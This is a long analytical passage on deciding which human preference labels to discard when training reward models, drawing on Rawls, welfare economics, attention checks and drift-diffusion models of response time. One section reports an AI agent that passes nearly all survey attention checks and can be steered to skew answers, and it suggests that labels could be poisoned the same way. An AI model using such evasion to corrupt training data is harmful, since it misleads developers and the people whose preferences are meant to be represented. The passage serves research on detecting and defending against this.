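Rawls (1951) faced a similar problem in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He wanted to test moral principles against people's judgements, so he needed to decide whose judgements to use without choosing people who already accepted the principles. He defines a competent judge as someone of at least normal intelligence who knows the relevant facts, reasons with an open mind and can imagine what other people's interests mean to them. The definition doesn't depend on what the judge concludes. If it did, the judges' support for a principle would be no evidence for it. Similarly, a developer who keeps only raters who prefer accurate answers can't then report that good raters prefer accuracy.

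Rawls applies further conditions to each judgement. Judges must have nothing to gain or fear from the decision, must have looked carefully into the facts, and must feel certain. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, preferably of a familiar kind. In a label filter, these conditions would justify dropping raters who earn a bonus for favoring one model, labels from people who never read the answers, and labels that the rater marked as a guess. They would also justify dropping the tired rater's late labels if she had stopped checking facts. It is less clear whether the late hour alone would justify this, though Rawls says we would have little confidence in principles drawn from the judgements of people under strong physical duress.

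Rawls also excludes judgements that people reach by consciously applying ethical principles, because those judgements can't be a fair test of the same principles. This condition would cause trouble for most labelling projects, since raters usually work from the developer's written guidelines. Their labels can't show that the guidelines match what people value, though they may show how well the raters applied them.

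Rawls's method depends in two places on what a judgement concludes. He requires a judgement to be stable, meaning that competent judges have generally decided similar cases in the same way at other times and places. If they are split, none of their judgements count. Used as a filter, this rule would remove contested items and the labels of lone dissenters. It fails the swap test because a dissenter's label would be kept if it were reversed. Rawls also allows a well-supported principle to overturn a judgement that still conflicts with it after reflection. He would like to find a factual mistake or a narrow bias that explains the judgement, but doesn't require one. A developer who borrowed this step could delete labels because of the answers they favor. Rawls counted disagreement against a judgement because he was looking for the moral insight that competent people share. A developer who wants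 to learn how people's preferences differ has no reason to count disagreement against a label.

### Bernheim and Rangel's criterion

Economists ran into this problem when they found that people's choices depend on things like the wording of a question, which made it unclear which choice a policymaker should respect. Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to answer this without any theory of what people really want. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation such as the timing of the choice or how the options are presented. Roughly, they count one option as unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Where choices conflict, they accept that the answer is ambiguous.

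They allow the analyst to discard a choice if evidence other than the choice itself shows that the person misunderstood the options. For example, suppose someone picks x after hearing the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or an eye doctor certifies that the person is blind, the person could not have read the written part, so the choice of x is the better guide. They define a mistake as a choice made under suspect conditions that the same person's choices under better conditions contradict. American tourists who step into a London street after looking only to the left are making a mistake in this sense, because they would choose differently if they noticed the traffic.

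A label filter built on this criterion could drop a comparison if the log shows that the second answer never loaded, or if the rater fails a simple question about its content. It could not drop a comparison merely because the rater chose the warmer answer or chose inconsistently. When conditions look bad but there is no hard evidence, as in the fourth hour of a session, Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating the choices as provisionally suspect and checking whether the conclusions change without them. A developer would train the reward model with and without the late labels and report any difference.

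They don't count hunger as an ancillary condition, because it affects what is good for a person as well as how the person chooses. Tiredness could work the same way. If people like warmer answers when they are tired, labels from tired raters may be good evidence of what to give tired users but poor evidence of what to give everyone else.

The criterion is less neutral when it depends on whether people misjudged the consequences of their choices. Bernheim and Rangel treat such choices as suspect, and they argue from neuroscience that drug cues cause people with an addiction to make this kind of error. A developer could apply the same reasoning to raters who choose flattery, arguing that they misjudge how it will affect them. That might be true, but the developer would need evidence about those raters and those effects. Without it, the filter would rest on a judgement about flattery.

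### The missing inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to removing errors from people's choices to reveal their true preferences. They argue that this treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have found plenty of evidence for the shell, but nobody has explained how the agent inside would reason or why its preferences would be consistent.

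They illustrate this with Joe, who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, intelligence and self-control, and who knows everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake. If those facts don't settle which is better for him, he can also take whichever is at the front without an error of reasoning. Removing all of Joe's errors therefore may not reveal a preference between cake and fruit, because he may not have one.

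An experiment with coffee mugs shows why finding a bias doesn't identify the unbiased answer. Students who were given a mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. The wording of the offer seems a poor reason for such a gap, but the result doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. The same problem arises with a rater who always prefers the answer on the left. If she picks A when A is on the left and B when B is, the developer knows that position affected her, but not which answer she would have picked if it hadn't.

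Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. Energy companies sometimes sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, and a customer who pays more than necessary has made a mistake, because the options can be ranked by price without relying on anyone's opinion. On this view, a filter could correct labels against an outside standard, such as whether a sum is right. For everything else, they suggest regularisation, which means adjusting the data to fit a useful model without claiming to have found anyone's true preferences. For instance, a developer could record the left-clicking rater's two answers as a tie, because the basic Bradley–Terry model has no term for an answer's position on the screen.

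The critics' main targets are other economists, though they describe Bernheim and Rangel's approach as similar. The objection is weaker against Bernheim and Rangel, who avoid claims about hidden preferences and leave conflicts unresolved. A blind person who couldn't read the options has misunderstood them whether or not there is a rational agent inside. *The econ within or the econ above* defends cleaning up choices, arguing that it requires only a standard of coherence for people's attitudes, not an inner agent who reasons. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, sides with the critics on different grounds, arguing that economists model people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy. If so, the tired rater may have no exact rate at which she would trade accuracy for warmth at any point in her session. The developer could still train on the labels she gave while rested, but would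 have to defend this as a decision about what kind of model to build.

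## Inattention

Inattention is arguably the most value-neutral reason to distrust a label. A rater who clicks without reading the answers can't be expressing an opinion about them. The tired rater's late choices are harder to interpret because she has at least looked at both answers.

### Skipping the first step

Answering a question properly takes four steps: understanding what it asks, recalling relevant information, forming a judgement and choosing the response that matches. Rettig and Blom (2024) explain in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths* that people filling in online surveys can skip the first step, after which they cannot give a meaningful answer. An inattentive rater skips the same step when she compares two answers.

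A hasty rater has read at least part of the comparison, so her label still contains some information about what she prefers. A rater with no opinion may read every word and still have no preference to report. Fatigue is one possible cause of inattention, but a developer can discard an unread comparison without knowing whether the rater was tired, bored or distracted.

### Why an unread label carries no opinion

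Suppose a rater who isn't reading clicks on the left 60% of the time, and the platform decides at random which answer goes on the left. She picks A half the time, whether or not she would have preferred it:

P(picks A | would prefer A) / P(picks A | would prefer B) = 0.5 / 0.5 = 1

A labeler who chooses at random because she isn't paying attention is equally likely to pick either response, regardless of which she prefers. In the Bradley–Terry model, her β, which sets how strongly her choices depend on her preferences, is zero. Her label therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and by Bayes' rule it should not change anyone's estimate of what she prefers. This is true whatever her values are and whatever the developer hopes to find. The label can be deleted without losing information about her preferences, and should be, because keeping it pulls the result towards an even split.

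Armstrong and Mindermann's proof still applies, so the filter needs an assumption that choices alone can't justify. But it only has to assume that people can't judge text they haven't taken in. Bernheim and Rangel would, for the same reason, set aside a choice between written descriptions if the person chose in a dark room. People who disagree about warmth, accuracy or flattery could all accept this assumption.

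The argument applies only to labels that don't depend on the item. Developers can't observe attention, so they rely on checks and patterns that sometimes flag attentive raters too.

### Attention checks

An instructed-response check tells people which option to pick. In a labelling task, the instruction might appear in the middle of one of the two answers. A bogus item asks whether people agree with something impossible, such as having been born on 30 February. Both kinds of check pass the swap test, as does the survey item about favorite colors.

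Inattentive raters sometimes pass an attention check by luck, with a one in eight chance on an eight-point scale. According to Rettig and Blom, some attentive people fail because they overthink the check or take an impossible statement as a figure of speech, and a small share deliberately refuse to follow the instruction. Refusal could be related to values, since someone who dislikes being told what to do may also dislike bossy answers. In one study they cite, more people complied when the researchers explained why the check was there.

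Attention checks can also change the behaviour they measure. Warning people about them seems to increase attention, but it may push people towards answers that make them look good, or teach them to look out for checks. Crowdworkers learn quickly and share what they know in forums. Schmidt and colleagues surveyed 198 workers on Mechanical Turk, who read faster and passed more of the checks as the survey went on, probably in part because they had learned what to expect.

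That survey also compared filters with removing people at random, and some filters did no better. Attention checks were among the filters that improved validity, but Schmidt and colleagues measured validity by the share of attention checks that the remaining people passed, so a filter that removes people for failing those checks was bound to do well.

### Gold questions with a verifiable answer

A gold question looks like ordinary work, so raters find it harder to spot than an odd instruction. For example, a developer could show two answers that are identical except that one gets a sum wrong. The error has to be the only difference, because an attentive rater might otherwise pick the wrong answer for another reason, such as its warmer tone.

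One two-way gold question can't identify random clickers, because half of them will get it right. A developer has to use several and decide how many mistakes to allow. If careful raters get each one right 95% of the time, the pass rates are:

| Rule | Random clickers who pass | Careful raters who pass |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 correct | 3% | 77% |
| At least 4 of 5 correct | 19% | 98% |
| At least 8 of 10 correct | 5% | 99% |

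The strict rule on five questions rejects nearly a quarter of the careful raters. Asking ten questions and allowing two mistakes works much better, but wastes twice as many comparisons. Even that rule mostly catches people who never read the items. A rater who reads 70% of them and guesses the rest would pass it 72% of the time.

A gold question can also test knowledge instead of attention. Rettig and Blom make this point about comprehension checks, which ask people a factual question about a text they have just seen. Passing correlates with education, so researchers risk excluding people who read the text but didn't understand it. Similarly, a rater who misses a subtle error in a chemistry answer may have read the answer closely, and her labels for tone could be as good as anyone's.

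### Patterns in the answers

Other detectors need no planted questions. A developer can look for raters who give the same answer many times in a row, or who nearly always choose one side of the screen. When the platform places the answers at random, someone who reads them should click left about half the time. If another rater clicks left on 75% of her items, one explanation is that she reads half of them and clicks left on the rest:

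share of unread items = 2 × share of left clicks − 1

A rater who often picks the left answer may not be reading, or she may read everything and lean left when the choice is close, which would be a bias. Unread items are more likely to come in streaks, but streaks also happen by chance. In a session of 200 comparisons, about one attentive rater in six will choose the same side at least ten times in a row. A developer who deleted every such run would lose good labels, but the deletions wouldn't favor either answer.

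Placing the answers randomly keeps this detector neutral. If an interface always put the newer model's answer on the right, a rater who sincerely preferred the newer model would look the same as one who always clicked right, so the developer couldn't remove the inattentive rater without also removing the sincere one.

Repeated answers on a rating scale are harder to interpret, because each position on the scale expresses an opinion and a rater may sincerely hold the same opinion about every item. In one pre-test reported in *A dataset on radical and extremist attitudes in Europe*, 11.3% of people gave the same answer to all six statements about right-wing radicalism, but only 1.4% did so for ten statements about general political attitudes. Shorter sets are easier to answer uniformly by chance, and someone who rejects radicalism may sincerely reject all six statements. The researchers attributed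 some of the high rates of extreme answers to genuine disagreement with strongly worded items. Similarly, a rater who gives ten insulting replies in a row the lowest score may have read all of them.

Sometimes a rater's comments contradict the answers she compared. If she writes that she chose answer A for its table, and A has no table, she probably didn't read it properly. The developer can check this without judging which answer is better. But if answer B has a table, she may have read both answers and mixed up their labels, in which case her vote should count for B.

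### Who fails, and what dropping them does

In the surveys by Berinsky and colleagues, first published in 2014, attention varied with gender, age and race, but barely with education. Other researchers have found a clearer link with education, and some have found no difference by age or gender. Most of these studies used students or people who had volunteered for online panels. Rettig and Blom instead used a panel recruited from a random sample of the German population. The text before one of their questions, about leaving the European Union, included an instruction to click on a logo instead of answering, which nobody could do by accident.

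Attention was related to age, gender, education, experience with the panel and the device people used. It also depended heavily on the length of the text. Rettig and Blom concluded that removing inattentive people would probably bias the sample, and that researchers should write shorter questions instead.

This is consistent with the argument that a label given without reading the item expresses no opinion, because the damage comes mainly from losing the labels that inattentive raters gave to items they did read. Suppose a developer has 100 younger raters who each read 70% of their items and 100 older raters who each read 90%. Everyone labels the same number of items. The developer gives each rater one perfectly accurate attention check and drops anyone who fails it.

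| | Younger raters' share of the labels that someone read |
|---|---|
| Delete only the unread labels | 44% |
| Drop every rater who fails the check | 38% |

If 60% of the younger raters and 40% of the older ones prefer A, dropping the raters who fail lowers A's share of the labels from people who read the item from 48.8% to 47.5%. A shift that small would matter only on a close question, but the developer gains little from it, since many of the raters who pass will still skip items. Dropping raters makes more sense when inattention is concentrated in a few people. If 30 of the younger raters never read anything and the other 70 always do, removing the 30 loses no labels from anyone who read the items.

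Text length causes a problem even when every group of raters is equally attentive. Raters will skip reading long answers more often, so even a perfect filter will leave fewer labels for those answers. The filter won't favor either side of a comparison, but the reward model will have less evidence about questions that need long answers, such as legal or medical ones. Collecting extra labels for those questions would help.

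### Bad answers from people who were reading

Many worthless answers come from people who are paying attention. Pew Research Center's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents* covered 62,639 people in six online samples. Respondents counted as bogus if they lived outside the country, gave several answers that didn't fit the question, took the survey more than once, or approved of everything regardless of the question. They made up 7% of the crowdsourced sample, 5% on average of the panels that anyone could join, and 1% of the panels recruited by address.

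Pew flagged 1.5% of all respondents for speeding, which meant finishing in under three minutes when the median was seven. Of the bogus respondents, 87% were not speeders, 84% passed an attention check, and 76% did both. Passing the attention check was therefore weak evidence that a respondent was genuine. Bogus respondents did fail it more often, at 16% compared with 1.4% of all respondents.

Pew counted bogus respondents, who were not necessarily inattentive, so these figures don't show that attention checks miss 84% of inattentive people. Many bogus respondents seemed to be trying hard to give acceptable answers. In the crowdsourced sample, they took a median of 701 seconds, compared with 489 for other people. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science, offers a likely reason. It describes Litman's finding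 that many apparent bots were people abroad with little English who were answering surveys for money.

One part of Pew's definition fails the swap test, because it counted people who approved of everything as bogus but not people who disapproved of everything. Pew had reason to think that fraudulent respondents lean towards approval. In a label filter, though, the same rule would remove undiscriminating praise and keep undiscriminating criticism, which would lower the average score of every answer.

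### When a chatbot does the reading

A rater can now paste both answers into a chatbot and click on whichever one it recommends. Her label then depends on the item even though she has taken in none of it, because the chatbot's recommendation depends on the item. The ratio in the argument above is no longer 1 for the chatbot's preferences, though it may still be 1 for hers. The reward model then learns the chatbot's preferences as if they were a person's.

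Copied labels are systematic errors, like the votes of raters who always pick the longer answer, so collecting more of them doesn't help. They are hard to find, but a developer who does find them can reject them without any view on A and B, because they aren't the rater's own judgements.

There is no good estimate of how many preference labels raters copy from a chatbot. The evidence is mostly about written answers, where a chatbot saves more typing. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, most often because of the writing style or an unusually fast completion time. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to help fill in the survey itself. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of participants on the survey platform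 Prolific admitted using AI for open-ended questions.

More direct evidence comes from internal Scale AI documents, described by Futurism, about a program that was supposed to use experts to train Google's models. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes", and many of them still got paid.

An annotator can also have an AI do the whole task. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that answers surveys in the character of an invented person. Using an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, the agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Adding one sentence to its instructions cut the share of its answers naming China as America's main military rival from 86% to 12%. Someone who wanted to influence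 a reward model could presumably skew preference labels in the same way while still passing attention checks.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that an agent can pass a survey much more easily than it can stay on a platform, where it would need a believable account history and would have to avoid checks for coordinated activity. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, which funded a study described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not human, but around 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. Westwood replied that nobody outside Prolific could test its detection tool.

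The newest study is independent of that tool and found more. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. They kept the five tests that few people but many agents failed, which did not include an ordinary attention check. The most effective test looked for unnatural typing, such as an overly even rhythm. On seven platforms, between 6% of respondents (Prolific) and 41% (Mechanical Turk workers) failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. An agent designed with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1.

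The tests rely mostly on process evidence, but removing everyone who fails them can still affect the result. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the tests gave an average rating of 2.47, and those who passed gave 1.04. Removing those who failed brought the Mechanical Turk average close to that of the people tested in person, which suggests that AI answers had inflated it. But some of those who failed may have been people who looked up or pasted answers and who sincerely think that using AI is fine. In that case, the filter would remove the people most likely to hold that view.

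### Copied labels can look better than honest ones

In the Prolific study, chatbots outperformed people on nearly all measures of answer quality. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI models, trained annotators and 165 crowdworkers on tasks from political science, such as sorting texts into categories. The models agreed with the trained annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other, while the crowdworkers agreed with the annotators less often. A developer who ranked crowdworkers by their agreement with trained annotators could therefore rank those who copied a chatbot highest.

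Copying a chatbot's answer might be acceptable for a task with a correct answer, but it would defeat the purpose of collecting preferences, because a chatbot has no experience of its own to report. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that an AI agent can answer questions about a shampoo fluently without having used it. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, AI-written answers were more alike and more positive than answers people had written before ChatGPT, especially about social groups. Copied labels could similarly hide disagreement among annotators.

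When a label is only a click, a developer can't use writing style to detect that a rater copied it from a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether a rater's choices contain information that a chatbot could not have supplied. The developer asks a chatbot to label the items, then groups the items by its answer. Within each group, a rater's score is how often she agrees with another rater on the same item, minus how often her answer on one item matches the other rater's answer on a different item. Someone who copies the chatbot gives the same answer to every item in a group, so the two rates cancel out.

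For example, take the items on which the chatbot picks A. Suppose 80% of attentive raters pick A on half of these items, and 20% pick A on the other half. Comparing different people with a typical attentive rater gives these scores:

| Rater | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive, with typical tastes | 68% | 50% | +18 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
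| Copies the chatbot | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reads everything and agrees with the chatbot each time | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Attentive, with the opposite tastes | 32% | 50% | −18 |

The method requires human answers to have more in common with each other than the chatbot's answers can explain, and they usually did on two sets of subjective labels. It identified simulated cheats more reliably than the alternatives when the crowd was mixed. It works best if the developer uses the same chatbot as the raters, and it can't reliably catch a rater who forms her own opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's.

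The last two rows of the table show that the score depends partly on raters' values. Zhang, Pang and colleagues assume that attentive raters are alike, so a careful rater with unusual tastes can score worse than a cheat. A rater who sincerely shares the chatbot's preferences also looks the same as one who copied them. To tell those two apart, a developer would need evidence of how they worked, such as a log showing that one of them copied both answers out of the page before choosing.

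## Haste

The time a rater took is some of the easiest process evidence to record, and a very fast label looks suspicious. But a rater can be fast for three quite different reasons:

- She didn't read the answers.
- She read them but settled for less evidence than usual, which is haste in the strict sense.
- She strongly preferred one answer and had little to think about, so her label is better evidence than most.

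A developer would want to delete a label given without reading the material, give a hasty label less weight, and keep one that reflects a strong preference. All three may take the same number of seconds, and a rule based on time alone would then treat them alike.

### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists have used the drift-diffusion model since the 1970s to explain how choices relate to decision times. It describes a decision as a noisy build-up of evidence. A rater comparing answers A and B starts with a running total of zero. As she thinks, the total moves up when something favors A and down when something favors B, with plenty of random movement. She picks A if the total reaches an upper threshold, b, and B if it reaches the lower one, −b.

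The drift, v, is the average speed at which the total moves towards A. It represents how much more she likes A than B, and is negative if she prefers B. The threshold represents how much evidence she demands before she decides. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, give the standard formulas for her choices and her average time:

chance of picking A = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

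mean time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The decision takes less time when the preference is strong and more when the threshold is high. The units of time are arbitrary, and the formula leaves out the time the labeler needs to read the answers.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model, with v as A's lead in reward and 2b as the rationality parameter β. A rater who halves her threshold b therefore halves her β. This is a principled reason for developers to lower β for hasty labels instead of deleting them, provided they can tell which labels are hasty.

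Time alone won't tell them. Two very different raters can take almost exactly as long:

| Rater | v | b | Mean time | Picks the answer she likes better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference, high threshold | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 98% |
| Weak preference, low threshold | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 57% |

Deleting every label that took less than 0.3 would remove 40% of the second rater's labels, which are barely better than chance, and 33% of the first rater's, which are nearly all correct.

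Choices alone don't separate haste from indifference, because in a drift-diffusion model the probability of each choice depends only on the threshold b multiplied by the drift v. A rater with a drift of 0.4 and a threshold of 0.5 picks A 60% of the time, and so does a rater with a drift of 0.2 and a threshold of 1. But the first takes 0.25 units of time on average and the second takes 0.99.

Choices and times together are enough to find v and b. Half the logarithm of the odds of picking A gives b × v. Subtracting the share of choices for B from the share for A, then dividing the result by the mean time, gives v/b. For the rater with the strong preference, both numbers are 2, so v must be 2 and b must be 1. This calculation needs many labels from the same rater on the same or equally matched pairs, but most raters see each pair once.

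### How a cut-off can change the winner

A time limit passes the swap test, but it can still favor one side if its supporters have weaker preferences. Suppose 100 raters compare A with B, and all of them read both answers and have a threshold of 1. A minority of 35 strongly prefer A, with a drift of 2, and the other 65 slightly prefer B, with a drift of −0.5. Because people with weak preferences often pick the answer they like less, A wins with about 52% of the labels.

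| | Strongly prefer A | Slightly prefer B | A's share of all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels before the filter | 35 | 65 | 52% |
| Labels left after deleting those under 0.3 | 23 | 55 | 48% |

Although no one in this example was careless, the filter removes a third of the labels from people with strong preferences and only 15% of everyone else's, so B wins.

Raters who find an answer offensive may reject it without finishing it, for example because the first line contains an insult, while raters who don't mind the insult go on to compare the details. A minimum time based on how long both answers take to read would then discard more labels from the raters who objected than from those who didn't.

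### What happened when researchers removed fast answers

Survey researchers have used minimum response times for much longer than AI developers have, and they disagree about where to set them. Zhang and Conrad (2014), in *Speeding in Web Surveys*, counted an answer as too fast if it took less than 300 milliseconds per word of the question. They note that college students typically read at about 200 milliseconds per word, so a student who read a 20-word question in four seconds and answered it less than two seconds later would have been counted as speeding. They intended the threshold to identify people who often answered fast, not to judge single answers.

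Other limits are much looser. *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?* excluded people who read at least two of its moral stories at more than 675 words per minute, or about 89 milliseconds per word. This still removed 54 people, a fifth of the sample. *Shifting norms, static behaviour*, a study of meat eating, dropped anyone who spent less than five seconds on a text that should take about 13 seconds to read. For a pair of AI answers totalling 400 words, the limit of 300 milliseconds per word would require two minutes of reading, while the limit of 675 words per minute would require only 36 seconds. The looser limit comes much closer to excluding only people who could not have read the text.

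In Zhang and Conrad's data from 5,523 members of a Dutch panel, people answered faster than the speeding threshold on an average of 15 out of 54 questions. People in the fastest quarter in both halves of the survey chose the same response for every statement in an average of 1.9 of eight grids, compared with 1.0 for everyone else. Frequent speeding was therefore associated with less careful answers, although even persistent speeders varied their responses in most grids. The association was much stronger among people with less education.

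Over 40% of people aged 18 to 34 were persistent speeders, compared with under 5% of those aged 65 or over. Zhang and Conrad suggest that older people may think more slowly, be more willing to make an effort, or both. A developer who dropped persistent speeders would lose many young raters without knowing which explanation was right. Setting a separate limit for each age group would keep the balance between ages but hold young raters to a different standard.

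*Too Fast, too Straight, too Weird* (Leiner, 2019) tested several signs of meaningless answers that researchers can record without adding questions to a survey. Completion time identified careless answers most reliably, but none of the signs could detect people who were deliberately faking. In line with this second result, Pew Research Center found that 87% of bogus respondents did not finish unusually fast.

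However, removing fast answers may not change much. In *Exploring the Effects of Removing 'Too Fast' Responses and Respondents*, Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2015) removed either fast respondents or only their fast answers on particular pages from nine online surveys. Neither method changed the overall distribution of answers. The estimated effects of one variable on another moved by about one standard error on average, which is within ordinary sampling error, and rarely by more than two. They concluded that speeding mostly adds random noise, if it makes any difference.

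This is roughly what we would expect from simple arithmetic. If 10% of labels are random and careful raters split 60 to 40, the recorded split is 59 to 41, so a perfect filter would change it by only one point. The result should reassure developers who worry that time limits distort opinion, but it also means that time limits bring little benefit on questions like these. It may not carry over to preference labels, because survey questions are short and often ask about opinions people already hold, while raters have to form a view of two long answers they have never seen.

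Fast answers can be systematically biased. *Determining Survey Satisficing of Online Longitudinal Survey Data* cites a study in which speeders were more likely to choose the options listed first. Unless the platform randomizes the order of A and B, this habit will favor the model whose answer usually appears first.

Greszki and colleagues also found that people's speed varied considerably within a survey. In Zhang and Conrad's data it was fairly stable, but 35% of the people in the fastest quarter during the first half were no longer in it during the second. Both results are reasons to remove individual labels rather than raters. The limit may also need to change during a session, because raters often speed up.

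Some methods avoid a fixed limit. *A response time based latent response mixture model* treats survey data as a mixture of careful and careless answers, and uses response times to estimate which are which. The method relies on careless people being quick, so it could misclassify quick answers that reflect a strong preference, and would miss a careless person who leaves the page open while watching television. A platform can also alert raters who answer quickly before it records their labels. In an experiment described in *Electronic Questionnaires Design and Implementation*, people who answered a grid in under 300 milliseconds per word saw a message saying that they seemed to have answered very quickly. A rater with a strong preference could confirm her choice, and the developer would keep her label.

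### Using time to measure how strong a preference is

If fast labels sometimes reflect strong preferences, developers could learn from response times instead of using them to discard labels. Sawarni and colleagues show that this helps most when nearly everyone agrees. With a threshold of 1, a rater whose drift is 2 picks A 98.2% of the time, and one whose drift is 3 picks it 99.8% of the time. A developer would need hundreds of labels to notice that difference, but the mean response time falls from 0.48 to 0.33, which is much easier to see. Sawarni and colleagues prove that as rewards grow, the error in a reward model trained on choices alone can grow exponentially, while the error in their model, which also uses response times, grows far more slowly. They assume that all raters share the same rewards and, in their main results, the same known threshold.

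*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It groups each rater's comparisons and sorts them from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to predict which answer the rater preferred in each comparison, and to predict a larger gap between the two answers for faster comparisons. If a rater took 1.2 seconds on one pair and 2.3 on another, the method assumes only that she felt more strongly about the first pair. It never compares her times with anyone else's, so it doesn't treat a rater who is slow at everything as having weak preferences. When a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the standard Bradley–Terry loss.

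The method worked well in simulations, where response times did depend on the strength of preference. It matched the standard model's accuracy with 61% to 83% of the data, depending on how noisy the times were. The advantage disappeared when Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the times.

They then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of AI answers labeled by 227 people, and scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, a standard test:

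| How the method ranked the comparisons | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| No ranking (standard model) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Recorded time | 47.2% |
| Agreement between raters | 55.6% |

Real rating times were no more useful than random numbers, and both made the reward model worse. The method's success with agreement suggests that the problem was the times rather than the method. MultiPref's recorded times included the time raters spent saying how strong their preference was, judging the answers on several qualities and writing a justification. The times depended heavily on the length of the answers (a correlation of 0.47 for the typical rater) and hardly at all on how far other raters agreed (−0.08). Kaufmann and colleagues also suggest that some fast raters may have done poor work, and the method would have treated their speed as a sign of strong preferences when it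 compared raters with each other.

One dataset isn't enough to show that response times are useless for filtering preference labels. They might be a better signal if platforms timed the choice separately from the reading and the paperwork. But so far developers have little basis for treating a fast label on a long answer as either careless or strongly felt.

### Recovering an average from anonymous raters

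Developers often have only one or two labels from each rater and can't tell which labels came from the same person. Pooling the choices then hides how strongly people feel. Suppose 30 of 100 raters strongly prefer A, with a drift of 2, and 70 slightly prefer B, with a drift of −0.5. B wins with 52% of the labels, but the average drift is 0.25 in favor of A.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a developer can recover this average from choices and times, even with one label per anonymous rater. If everyone has the same threshold, their formula converts each label into a vote for the chosen answer, and the size of the vote depends on how long the rater took. The average of these votes, counting those for B as negative, approaches the average drift as the number of labels grows. The formula gives these votes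 for two possible thresholds:

| Time taken | Size of vote if b = 1 | Size of vote if b = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.0 | 5.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

This gives the fastest labels the most weight, which is the reverse of a speed limit. If some raters click without reading, their labels will count the most. Random clicks would make the result much noisier, and a habit of clicking on the longer answer would strongly bias it toward length. A developer would first have to remove labels given without reading, without using response time in a way that also removed strong preferences.

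The method estimates the threshold from the fastest labels, so the developer doesn't need to know it in advance. But the method assumes that all raters share one threshold. Echenique and colleagues prove that if thresholds vary, the estimate moves towards the lowest one in the pool as the data grows, even if few raters have it. Suppose most raters have a threshold of 1 and a hasty minority has 0.7. With enough data, the method will use the right-hand column of the table for everyone. A careful rater who takes 0.5 then gets a vote of 0.2 instead of 1.0, so a few hasty raters make everyone else's preferences look weaker.

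The error is small if the thresholds are close together. If they differ between known groups, such as people using different interfaces, the developer can estimate a threshold for each group. But a filter for haste is supposed to find differences between individual raters, and the developer can't estimate those from one label per rater.

Reading time causes another problem, because the basic method treats all recorded time as deliberation. Echenique and colleagues can correct for reading time that is the same for everyone, but not for reading time that varies unpredictably between raters. They tested the basic method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between less money today and more money later. It came slightly closer to the group's average preferences than a model trained on choices alone, with a similarity of about 0.998 compared with 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match. They haven't tested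 it on comparisons of AI answers, which involve much more reading.

The method passes the swap test because a label has the same weight whichever answer the rater chose. But it assumes that preferences should count in proportion to their strength, and that strength means the same thing for everyone. Echenique and colleagues openly defend this as a utilitarian standard. A developer who thinks each rater should have an equal say would reject that standard and conclude, in the example above, that the raters prefer B.

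### Whether slower judgements are more accurate

In the drift-diffusion model, whether a slow answer is more accurate than a quick one depends on why it was slow. If a rater with a drift of 0.5 raises her threshold from 0.5 to 1, her mean time rises from 0.24 to 0.92, and she picks the answer she likes better 73% of the time instead of 62%. But if her threshold stays the same, the labels she happened to take longer over are no more accurate than her quick ones on the same pair. Telling raters to take their time could therefore improve the labels, but keeping only the slow ones would not.

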